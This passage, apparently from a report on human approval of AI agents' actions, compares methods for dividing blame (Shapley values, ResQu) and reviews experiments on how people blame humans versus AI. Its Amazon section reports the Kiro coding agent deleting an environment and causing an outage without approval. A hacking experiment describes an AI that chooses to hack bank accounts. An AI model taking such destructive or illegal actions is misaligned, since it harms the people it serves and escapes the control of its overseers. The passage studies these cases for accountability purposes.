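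The probabilities in these formulas are the person's own beliefs. An approver who wrongly thought the agent made only 5 bad proposals per 1,000 would have a tenth of the blame, so overtrusting the agent would be an excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the beliefs are reasonable, and Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care less about what a doctor knew than about what the doctor should have known. A company could use the error rate it had told approvers to expect. It is harder to say what an agent should have believed, but its developer's test results would be one place to start.

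Beliefs about other people can also become an excuse. Suppose again that a single yes sends the email, and each of two reviewers is sure the other will approve. Neither yes raises the probability of harm, so δ is zero for both. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, argues that people should first minimise the probability of the harm and then, if possible, the probability of being a cause of it. On this view both reviewers are responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause by saying no, even if the email had gone out anyway.

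### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total among several parties. To divide harm between the agent and the human, a company chooses a reference behaviour for each, meaning a standard for proposing or checking. It then replaces actual behaviour with reference behaviour one party at a time, notes how much harm each replacement removes, and averages each party's results over every possible order.

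With two parties there are only two orders. Take an agent that makes no bad proposals as the reference proposer and the strong checker as the reference approver:

| Order of replacement | Harm removed by improving the agent | Harm removed by improving the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first | 43.2 | 0 |
| Approver first | 5.5 | 37.7 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **24.35** | **18.85** |

If the company improves the agent first, a better approver has no errors left to catch. If it improves the approver first, 5.5 errors still get through, and a perfect agent would then remove them. The two averages add up to the 43.2 errors that occurred.

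The calculation reduces to two short formulas:

agent's share = (*p* − reference *p*) × average of the actual and reference miss rates

approver's share = (reference *d* − *d*) × average of the actual and reference bad-proposal rates

No real agent is perfect, so a company might use a reference agent that makes 10 bad proposals per 1,000. The reference pair would let through 1.1 errors, which count against neither party, leaving 42.1 to divide. The agent's share is 40 × 0.487 = 19.48 and the approver's is 0.754 × 30 = 22.62, so the approver now has the larger share although neither behaved differently. The shares are equal when the reference agent makes about 6.4 bad proposals per 1,000.

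The reference approver matters even more:

| Reference approver | Bad proposals per 1,000 from the reference agent | Agent's share | Approver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (*d* = 100%) | 0 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Strong checker (*d* = 89%) | 0 | 24.35 | 18.85 |
| Strong checker (*d* = 89%) | 10 | 19.48 | 22.62 |
| Tester early in a session (*d* = 17%) | 0 | 42.35 | 0.85 |

The Shapley value therefore splits the blame equally when the company demands perfection from both sides. The last row uses the early-session catch rate from Anthropic's study, and by that standard the weak checker is almost blameless. It is hard to justify blaming a person for failing to match the strong checker, an automated classifier, although it would be fair to ask why the company used a person for the job.

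Adding approvers also changes the agent's share of the blame, even if its proposal stays the same. With perfect references, the agent gets half the blame for a bad email that one person approved. If two people approved it and either could have blocked it, the agent and both approvers get a third each. If one approval was enough and both approved, the agent gets two-thirds and each approver gets a sixth.

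### What a blame method should satisfy

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, set out the properties one might want from a method for dividing blame among agents that share a goal and act over many steps. They divide the loss, which is the gap between the best result the group could have achieved and the result it did achieve. They compare each agent or subgroup with the best it could have done given how the others behave.

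Besides the Shapley value, they consider marginal contribution, which blames each party for whatever loss it could have prevented by itself, and their own method, average participation.

| Property | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame is never more than the loss | yes | no | yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the loss | yes | no | weaker form |
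| Rationality: no party or group gets more blame than the loss it could have prevented | no | no | no |
| Symmetry: parties that contribute equally get equal blame | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance: a party that makes no difference gets none | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on how much a party's improvement would add, and never falls as that rises | yes | yes | no |
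| Performance monotonicity: behaving better never brings more blame if the others stay the same | no | yes | weaker form |

The Shapley value violates rationality when the parties can prevent a loss only by acting together. Suppose 20 errors would have been avoided only if the agent had listed its sources and the approver had read them. The Shapley value blames each party for 10 errors, although neither could have prevented any alone.

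The failure of performance monotonicity is more worrying for a company that wants to encourage good checking. It can occur once the time spent checking is counted, though not in the running example, where a higher catch rate always lowers the approver's share. Suppose that careful checking catches 89% of bad proposals but takes time that the company values as much as avoiding 20 harmful actions per 1,000 proposals, while weak checking takes no time. The approver can choose either, and the best possible agent makes no bad proposals.

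| Per 1,000 proposals | Careful checking | Weak checking |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, including time | 25.5 | 43.2 |
| Approver's blame, Shapley value | 10 | 8.85 |
| Approver's blame, marginal contribution | 0 | 17.7 |
| Approver's blame, average participation | 4.25 | 13.1 |
| Loss that average participation assigns to nobody | 15.2 | 8.5 |

Careful checking saves the company 17.7 but raises the approver's Shapley share of the blame from 8.85 to 10. This happens because one of the two orders in the Shapley calculation first replaces the agent with a perfect one. Careful checking would then waste 20, and the approver is blamed for half of that. An approver who wanted a low Shapley share would therefore check less carefully than the real agent requires.

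Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation that resembles an approval system. One agent steered a figure through a grid with hazards, and a second agent could override its moves at a small cost. The second agent performed best when it had an accurate model of the first agent's mistakes. In that case it received the least blame under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value.

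They also prove that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity, so a better formula will not remove the problem. Average participation is a compromise. When two parties both matter, it blames each for a third of what that party could have prevented alone plus a sixth of the total loss. This leaves some of the loss unassigned, and better behaviour is guaranteed never to bring more blame only while the same parties continue to matter. A company that keeps separate performance records can give up efficiency. Marginal contribution would then charge the agent in the running example with 43.2 errors and the approver with 37.7. The sum of 80.9 is meaningless, but each figure correctly measures how much harm one improvement would have prevented.

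Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that nobody should get more blame merely because the evidence is incomplete. They name this property after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For the approver who caught 3 of 20 seeded errors, the Shapley share against the strong checker and a perfect agent is 18.5 at the measured catch rate of 15% and 13.25 at 36%, the top of the confidence interval. Under Blackstone's principle, the lower figure is preferable, though they acknowledge that lower blame also weakens the incentive to improve. In their simulations, using the measured rate directly typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with uncertainty.

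### Measuring against an expected standard

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) criticize Shapley values and related causal methods for tending to assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, and for using real-world probabilities instead of the standard of knowledge that an AI system ought to meet.

The complaint about contribution is right that an agent's Shapley share depends on how many proposals it makes. If the office agent made 2,000 proposals of the same quality instead of 1,000, its share would double from 24.35 to 48.7. Dividing the share by the number of proposals fixes this. The complaint about standards is harder to answer, because the Shapley formula cannot determine whether the reference agent should make no bad proposals or 10.

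Qi and colleagues study systems in which an AI model decides most cases itself and flags the uncertain ones for a person. They sort errors by asking what would have happened if a person had decided every case:

- An avoidable error is one that the person would not have made. It counts against the AI and whoever designed the flagging.
- An inevitable error is one that the person would have made too. It counts against the person if the AI flagged the case, and against the AI and the designer if it did not.

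An unflagged inevitable error would have happened even if the AI had asked for help, so the failure to ask did not cause it. Qi and colleagues still blame the AI for it, because they hold that a responsible system should always consider whether asking might reduce the risk.

They tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, of which the AI had flagged only 2, so the "doctor" was responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. No human took part, so the numbers illustrate the method but don't measure how well doctors perform.

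An approval step differs because every proposal in the record has already reached a person. Applied literally, the scheme would assign approvers the mistakes they would have made on their own, and assign the agent and the designer the mistakes the approvers would have avoided. This is reasonable for automation bias. If an approver working alone would have typed the right address but accepted the agent's wrong one, the system made that person perform worse. But as a general rule it is too lenient on approvers, since checking the address is their job. It also requires the company to know what the approver would have done alone.

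### Responsibility as influence on the action

Engineers who design a system want to know how much difference a person in it will make on average, and blame for a particular accident doesn't tell them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, answer this with information theory. Their measure is

human responsibility = H(*Z* | everything the automation observed, inferred and chose) / H(*Z*)

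Here *Z* is the action the system finally carries out, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the automation's part. The person scores 0 if the automation's part completely determines the action, and 1 if it provides no information about the action.

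In the simplest case, the automation gives a verdict *Y* and the person's choice *X* determines the action. The formula becomes

human responsibility = [H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*)] / H(*X*)

Douer and Meyer apply this measure of responsibility to a hypothetical weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assume an ideal operator who knows how good the system is and combines its classification with independent observations. The better the system is compared with the operator, the more the operator should follow it, and the lower the operator's responsibility. In their numerical example, responsibility drops below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's. But it rises if the operator and the system's designers weigh the two kinds of error differently, which gives the operator reason to rely on the system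 less. Ignoring time pressure, the operator's score is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only veto it.

The model assumes that people and systems do not change over time, which is a strong assumption for approvers whose attention fades during a session. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals when behaviour changes.

Applying the formula to approvals takes some care. If *Z* were only "approved" or "rejected" and the agent always proposed something, knowing that it had made a proposal would remove no uncertainty, and anyone who ever rejected anything would score 100%. *Z* has to be the action itself, such as which email goes out, with "nothing" as one of the possibilities. Suppose the agent proposes eight kinds of action equally often, that each kind is equally likely to be bad, and that nothing in the agent's data shows which proposals are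 bad. If the approver rejects a share *r* of proposals, and H(*r*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *r*, the score is

H(*r*) / [H(*r*) + 3(1−*r*)]

where the 3 is the number of bits needed to pick one action out of eight. The weak checker rejects 0.68% of proposals and scores 1.9%. The strong checker rejects 4.45% and scores 8.4%.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

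Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In their first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. On each trial, they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a batch of intact items, which tended to be shorter, or defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification. The researchers controlled how well students could tell the batches apart by changing how much the two sets of lengths overlapped. Every student completed 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with an inaccurate one.

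In a second experiment, 30 students did a hard version of the task with two accurate systems. One system's threshold for calling an item defective suited the students' own payoffs, while the other system's threshold was much lower, so it raised many false alarms.

| Student's ability | System's ability | System's threshold | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
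|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Matching | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | Matching | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | Matching | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | Matching | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low | High | Matching (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low | High | Different (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Theoretical responsibility is the score an ideal participant would get, and measured responsibility comes from the students' actual choices. Felt responsibility is the average of the students' answers to three questions about how much they had relied on the system. Across the six groups, the correlation was 0.98 between theoretical and measured responsibility and 0.943 between measured and felt responsibility.

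Those correlations rest on six averages. They show that the groups came out in roughly the predicted order, but not that the predictions were accurate. The predicted responsibility score for low-ability students with an accurate system was 12%, but they scored 46% and 43%. They trusted themselves too much, so their higher scores went with worse decisions. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system's own was 2.3, so they would have done better by always following its light.

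The students had a fair sense of how much they contributed, but their estimates depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their measured contribution. Approvers might therefore feel less responsible after their company announces a better agent, even if their own checking hasn't changed.

Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, who approved almost everything, these students relied on the machine too little. The tasks were very different. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, 40% of the items were defective, and they could judge each rectangle for themselves. Most approvers get little feedback and see few bad proposals, so the experiments are weak evidence about how they would score.

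### Zero responsibility or 22 errors

Someone who approves everything scores 0 on ResQu, because the agent's proposal completely determines the action and the person adds no information. The Shapley calculation still assigns this person a large share of the blame. When the approver is compared with the strong checker and the agent with a perfect one, the approver's share is 22.25 of the 50 errors that get through.

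| Hypothetical approver | Escaped errors per 1,000 | Approver's Shapley share | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 22.25 | 0% |
| Weak checker | 43.2 | 18.85 | 1.9% |
| Strong checker | 5.5 | 0 | 8.4% |
| Rejects half at random | 25 | 9.75 | 40% |

The Shapley value compares what the approver did with what a reference approver would have done. ResQu uses no reference approver and measures only how much the actual one affects what happens, regardless of whether that effect is good. An approver who decides every proposal by coin toss scores 40%, nearly five times as much as the strong checker, while blocking 475 good proposals per 1,000. If the approver rejects everything, the score is undefined, because nothing ever runs and H(*Z*) is zero.

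A case from a dairy shows when a score of zero is fair. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty and the operator then starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, one of the 30 tanks gives a false alert, and the cleaning ruins the milk left inside. But 99.975% of alerts are true, and even when the operator suspects an error, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time. Climbing up to look delays production, which costs 750 shekels, whereas following the alert has an expected cost of about 11 shekels in spoiled milk. The best policy is to follow every alert, so the ideal operator scores zero on ResQu. Yet when Douer and colleagues described such an accident to five people at the dairy, the managers held the operator fully responsible.

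This operator's Shapley share is also zero if the reference approver is a sensible person who weighs costs, because that person would follow every alert too. In the office case, careful checking would have stopped 44.5 of the 50 errors. Unless checking costs more than those errors, a sensible reference approver would have done it, so the rubber-stamper receives a share of the blame. ResQu gives both people a score of zero and so cannot separate justified trust from neglect, whereas the Shapley value can if the company has chosen the reference honestly.

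### Which figure belongs on a reliability record

Neither figure is a good reliability statistic for an agent or an approver, because each party's score depends on the other's behaviour. Measured against a baseline of the strong checker and a perfect agent, the office agent's Shapley share is 24.35 in the office with the weak checker and 5.5 in the office with the strong one, although its proposals are the same. The weak checker's share falls from 18.85 to about 1.9 when the company buys the better agent, although the checking is the same. Shapley shares are some improvement on an equal split, since they make the agent look four and a half times worse in the weak checker's office rather than nearly eight times worse.

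The Shapley value is better for dividing a bill. If a company and its supplier must share the cost of 43.2 harmful actions, their shares have to add up to the total, and they can write the reference behaviours into their contract before anything goes wrong. The marginal contributions are more useful for deciding what to fix, because they show how many errors each change would have prevented, 43.2 with a perfect agent and 37.7 with the strong checker.

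ResQu is useful for auditing the approval step. A score near zero means the company's approvers hardly affect what the agent does. They may be right to defer, as at the dairy, or they may not be reading the proposals. Planting deliberate errors in some proposals can help the company tell which. The score would be a bad target for approvers, because they could raise it by rejecting proposals at random.

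If a company wants a record in units of harm, it can score each agent as if it worked with a standard approver, and each approver as if they worked with a standard agent. Suppose the standard approver catches half of all bad proposals and the standard agent makes 50 bad proposals per 1,000. The office agent then has 25 errors on its record in both offices, and the weak checker has 43.2 with either agent. These figures are *p* and *d* converted into harms, so the company still has to report false rejections separately.

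## How people and companies assign blame in practice

Before a company can apply a rule or formula to an escaped error, someone has to describe what happened. An engineer closes the incident ticket by choosing "tool error" or "user error", and a manager may later change the choice. If these people tend to blame one side, error rates calculated from their labels will partly reflect that tendency.

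Researchers have studied how people assign blame by asking them to judge invented accidents. Some experiments find that people blame the human and others find that they blame the machine, but much of this conflict arises because the experiments compared different things.

### A bank employee with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank and made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. The story left out which member had caused the mistake. Some participants read about a person and an AI system, and others read about two people. They all divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

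| Experiment and mistake | Whose share | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified client data | another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
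| 4: discrimination | participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper also prints 65.6 in place of 64.6, which would make the largest difference 14.2 points, but its regression results fit 64.6.

In all six comparisons, participants assigned the human a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Even so, participants in the first experiment held the AI more responsible than the human. They assigned the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, though less than they assigned a human colleague.

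Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing an AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to act otherwise. In the second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average difference between the two kinds of team. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their first answer. Seeing less of a mind in the AI did not account for the difference.

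The researchers did not preregister the experiments, meaning they had not committed to a particular analysis in advance. All four experiments used stories about a bank in which neither team member had to approve the other's proposals. Nyilasy and colleagues list "approval required" policies among the conditions that future experiments should vary.

A difference in blame of this size could still distort a comparison between an agent and an employee. Suppose a reviewer divides the running example's 43.2 escaped errors in the proportions of the fourth experiment. The reviewer would assign 15.5 errors to the agent, but 19.4 to a human colleague who had made exactly the same proposals. The company would conclude that the agent made a fifth fewer errors than the colleague.

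A form that lets reviewers blame only one party could make the distortion larger. If the slider answers about falsified data followed a bell curve, about 74% of people would have put more than half of the responsibility on the employee when the teammate was an AI, compared with 55% when the teammate was another human. If such reviewers had to choose one culprit per incident, they would blame the agent for about 11 of the 43.2 errors, and a human colleague in the agent's place for about 19. The estimate is rough because many people probably left the slider near the middle.

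### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) used a case closer to an approval in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one that steered and one that watched and could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second steered into the pedestrian. People blamed the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points on a 100-point scale.

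In other stories, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did nothing. When the machine steers and the human watches, this resembles an escaped error, because the machine chooses badly and the human lets it continue. When both were at fault, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies.

Later studies mostly found a smaller gap. It was 10.7 points when participants read what looked like a real newspaper article, but only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated this with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That last result is probably the best guide to public opinion, and a gap that small would hardly change a reliability record. A company's labellers may differ from the public, however.

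Having the last opportunity to act made no consistent difference to how much people blamed a driver. In one study people blamed the second driver about 7 points less than the first, and in the others the gap was under 2 points in either direction. So people don't seem to apply anything like the old legal rule of last clear chance when they judge these crashes.

### Experiments in which people blame the machine

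Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about a user, an AI and some hacked bank accounts. In the basic version, the user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 people who read this version rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. Other groups read versions that changed who made the decision:

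| What happened | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI told a person to hack | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, person chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. If the human and the AI had both knowingly taken part, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

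The table also helps reconcile the bank experiments with the common finding that people blame machines. An AI that chose to hack received 74 points, more than its user, but a human who made the same choice received 94. An AI can therefore get more blame than the person working with it but less than a human would get in its place. Many studies that find people blaming the machine make the first comparison, while Nyilasy and colleagues made the second.

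Certainty about what happened also matters. Participants know who chose the crime in the hacking story, but the bank story doesn't establish the cause, so they have to rely on their expectations about humans and AI. The setting may matter too, since the earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is mixed. People blamed the machine more in some studies of self-driving cars and everyday collaboration, but in a farming example they blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

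An approval falls somewhere between the first two rows of the table, because the agent chooses the action but the person sees it and allows it. None of the versions included an approval step, so we can't tell from them whether people would treat an approver more like the user who ordered the hacking or the user who only asked for money.

The number of parties in the story also affected the ratings. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, people blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame another party without blaming the user less. People filling in an incident form that lists "model", "tool" and "developer" may therefore assign fewer errors to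 the user than people whose form lists only "AI" and "user", even for identical incidents.

### Mock jurors and missed scans

In medicine, researchers have asked people to judge professionals who worked with an AI and made a harmful mistake. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, 1,334 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient in every group:

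| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The group most like an approved error is the one in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the finding. Jurors were about as likely to fault the radiologist there as when there was no AI. For the brain bleed, the share who faulted the radiologist was 6.3 percentage points lower when the AI also missed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). With about 130 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from about 18 points less blame to 6 points more. The study therefore provides no evidence that an AI's mistake makes jurors harsher on the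 human who shared it, though it can't rule out a small effect.

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right hurt the radiologist's case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that is always right, and that seeing error rates reminds them it isn't. This fits the drop from 72.9% to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false.

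That explanation fits less well when the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed and jurors heard that only 1% of the AI's "normal" results were wrong. The share siding with the patient fell from 50% to 34%, though hearing that an AI is so accurate should hardly make it seem less magical. Jurors may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good system missed it. If labellers think the same way, an agent's good record could make an approver's misses look more excusable. Their labels would then depend on the agent's record, which the labels are supposed to update.

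A second study by the same group, published in 2026, tested whether the order of work affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Some jurors were told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and others that the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice.

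The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times, so the extra reading did not help the patient, but it still reduced perceived fault by about 22 percentage points. Jurors may reasonably have taken it as a sign of care. A catch rate, however, counts careful and careless misses alike, so a reviewer who labels only careless misses as approver errors will overstate how well the approver catches errors.

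AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the effect of a double read is unknown when the AI also misses the abnormality. Evidence on that case would be more useful for understanding approvals, where the harm follows from the agent's own mistaken proposal.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In all of the scan cases, jurors could fault only the radiologist, who had not followed any harmful recommendation. Another experiment comes closer to a human approving an AI's proposal. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults about a cancer patient harmed by a drug dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical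 Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The table shows how reasonable people found the physician's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Accepted standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose | Rejected standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
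| US adults, repeat | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

The fairest comparison is between physicians who gave the same dose. Those who gave the standard dose, for example, had either followed the AI's advice or rejected its advice to give the unusual dose. In every sample, and for both doses, people rated the physician who had followed the AI's advice as more reasonable. The difference was about 1.2 points among US adults in 2020 but 0.4 in the repeat, and some of the German differences could be due to chance.

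People were not especially hard on a physician who accepted harmful advice from an AI, which is the medical version of approving a bad proposal. They judged a physician more harshly for overriding an AI that had apparently been right. But no group read about a physician working without an AI, so the experiments can't show whether people judge a physician more or less harshly for accepting an AI's bad advice than for making the same mistake alone.

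*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an experiment with real money. People chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or an AI, and others got no advice. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a chooser, who lost three points for each one spent.

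Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, and 4.3 points punishing those who had followed selfish advice. The punishment was the same whether a person or an AI had written the advice. When asked about responsibility, evaluators assigned 38% to a human adviser and 36% to an AI adviser, so they assigned slightly more to people who had followed an AI than to those who had followed a human.

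This result agrees with the bank experiments on the direction of the effect but suggests that the effect can be too small to matter for penalties. Leib and colleagues also preregistered their analysis of punishment, though not their analysis of responsibility. However, their evaluators could punish only the chooser, whose selfishness was deliberate, whereas an approver who misses an error usually means no harm.

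### Amazon's two disputes

In 2026, Amazon was involved in two public disputes about incidents with its own AI tools. The first was over the AWS outage described earlier. The Financial Times reported that the coding agent Kiro had caused the outage by deleting an environment, while Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). The system would usually have required a second person to approve the deletion, but this time it did not.

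The second dispute was about an incident in Amazon's retail business, in which an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI agent. Amazon called this user error too.

With Amazon's labels, neither incident counts against the tools. If the company labelled both "AI error" instead, both would count, but the records would leave out the permissions and the engineer who didn't check the advice.

Keeping separate records for the agent and the engineer makes the retail incident easy to log. The agent gave bad advice and the engineer failed to catch it, so each has one error. Even if Amazon's description of what the engineer did is entirely correct, the agent still made an error.

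The Kiro outage is harder to record because no second person reviewed the change, so no approver could have missed anything. The permissions belong on the organisation's record, but they don't explain why the agent chose to delete the environment. Whether that was a bad decision depends on what the engineers had asked for and what information Kiro had. If it was, it belongs on the agent's record as a harmful action taken without approval. Correcting one role's permissions won't help if the agent makes the same choice in another system where it legitimately has permission to delete things.

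Routinely using the label "user error" would in effect assign every error to the approver, leaving the agent with a clean record no matter how bad its proposals are.

### Who writes the label

Amazon developed Kiro, employed the engineers and explained the outage to the public. This gives it a commercial interest in clearing the tool of blame, because customers may hesitate to buy an agent that deletes production systems. Its explanation may still be true, but that interest is a reason to check it against the log.

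Other people who label errors have different interests. An engineer who approved a harmful change may prefer to blame the tool. When a company buys an agent from a supplier, the supplier benefits if an error is labelled "user error" and the buyer benefits if it is labelled "tool error", especially if the contract makes one of them pay. A manager who chose the agent may side with the supplier.

The bank experiments give a rough idea of how much self-protection might matter. In the fourth, participants assigned 55.6 points to themselves when they imagined working with the AI, but 64.1 to another person in the same position. This 8.5-point difference is about as large as the effect of replacing a human teammate with an AI. With the same splits, approvers who labelled the running example's errors themselves would attribute 19.2 of the 43.2 to the agent, compared with 15.5 if somebody else labelled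 them. A company that moves the labelling from approvers to a review team could therefore see the errors attributed to its agent fall by about a fifth without any change in the agent.

A company can reduce these effects by asking narrower questions than who was at fault. The form could ask whether the proposal would do harm if carried out, whether the screen showed the danger, and whether the approver allowed it. The answer to the first question goes on the agent's record regardless of the other two. The crash experiments give some reason to expect this to work. People judged consistently when only one driver had made a mistake, but treated human and machine differently when they had to weigh two mistakes together.

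It would also help if someone outside the team labeled a sample of incidents without knowing whether a person or an AI made the proposal. This would remove the difference that Nyilasy and colleagues found, at least where the text of the proposal doesn't reveal who or what wrote it. Neither measure was part of these experiments, so a company would have to check whether its own labels change.

### The moral crumple zone

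Many of these cases raise a concern that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control over what the system did.

The clearest support comes from the crash experiments, in which people blamed an automated car less when a human was supposed to be watching it and also failed to act. They rated the car's blame at 59.5 in that case, compared with 75.6 when the car was fully automated. Awad and colleagues saw something similar in the news after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, when a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators later found no evidence for it.

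Other results fit this pattern less well. Mock jurors did not clearly blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed when the AI had also missed it than when the radiologist missed it alone. People blamed an AI more than its user when the AI had chosen to hack, and when the developer had been careless, some of the blame shifted from the user to the developer. People's tendency to blame the machine less than the human in the crash stories nearly disappeared in the representative sample.

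None of the experiments fully tests Elish's idea of a crumple zone, because it is about people with little control. The human drivers in the crash stories could have swerved, and the radiologists could see the scan. The retail engineer at Amazon could presumably have checked the agent's advice, so "user error" may fairly describe that engineer's part, though it leaves out the agent's. The Kiro outage is closer to a crumple zone if "user error" refers to an engineer who had no say in the permissions, but not if that engineer set them.

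A company has to find out what the approver could have done before it can tell whether the approver deserves the blame or is a crumple zone. In the earlier example, the screen hid the danger in 30 of the 43.2 escaped errors. Labelling those 30 as approver errors would make the approver a crumple zone, but the label would be fair for the other 13.2.

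## How approval counts feed trust scores and autonomy

Labelling every incident takes work, but approval software already records how often people reject or correct the agent. Some designers put this figure into a trust score, which a company computes from an agent's record and uses to decide how much the agent may do without approval. Agents that people rarely reject get higher scores and more autonomy.

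With no false rejections (*f* = 0), the rejection rate equals *pd*, so it falls when the agent makes fewer bad proposals (lower *p*) or when the approver notices a smaller share of them (lower *d*).

### Promotion by correction rate

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns a professional's way of working and earns autonomy separately for each skill. At first it only observes. It then writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next tier, L1, a person approves its outputs before they have any outside effect. At L2, it works alone and the person steps in only for exceptions.

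To start drafting, the agent needs only a person's authorisation. For later promotions, the system divides its outputs into windows of equal size and calculates

correction rate = outputs that needed a human correction / all outputs in the window

The agent moves up if it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
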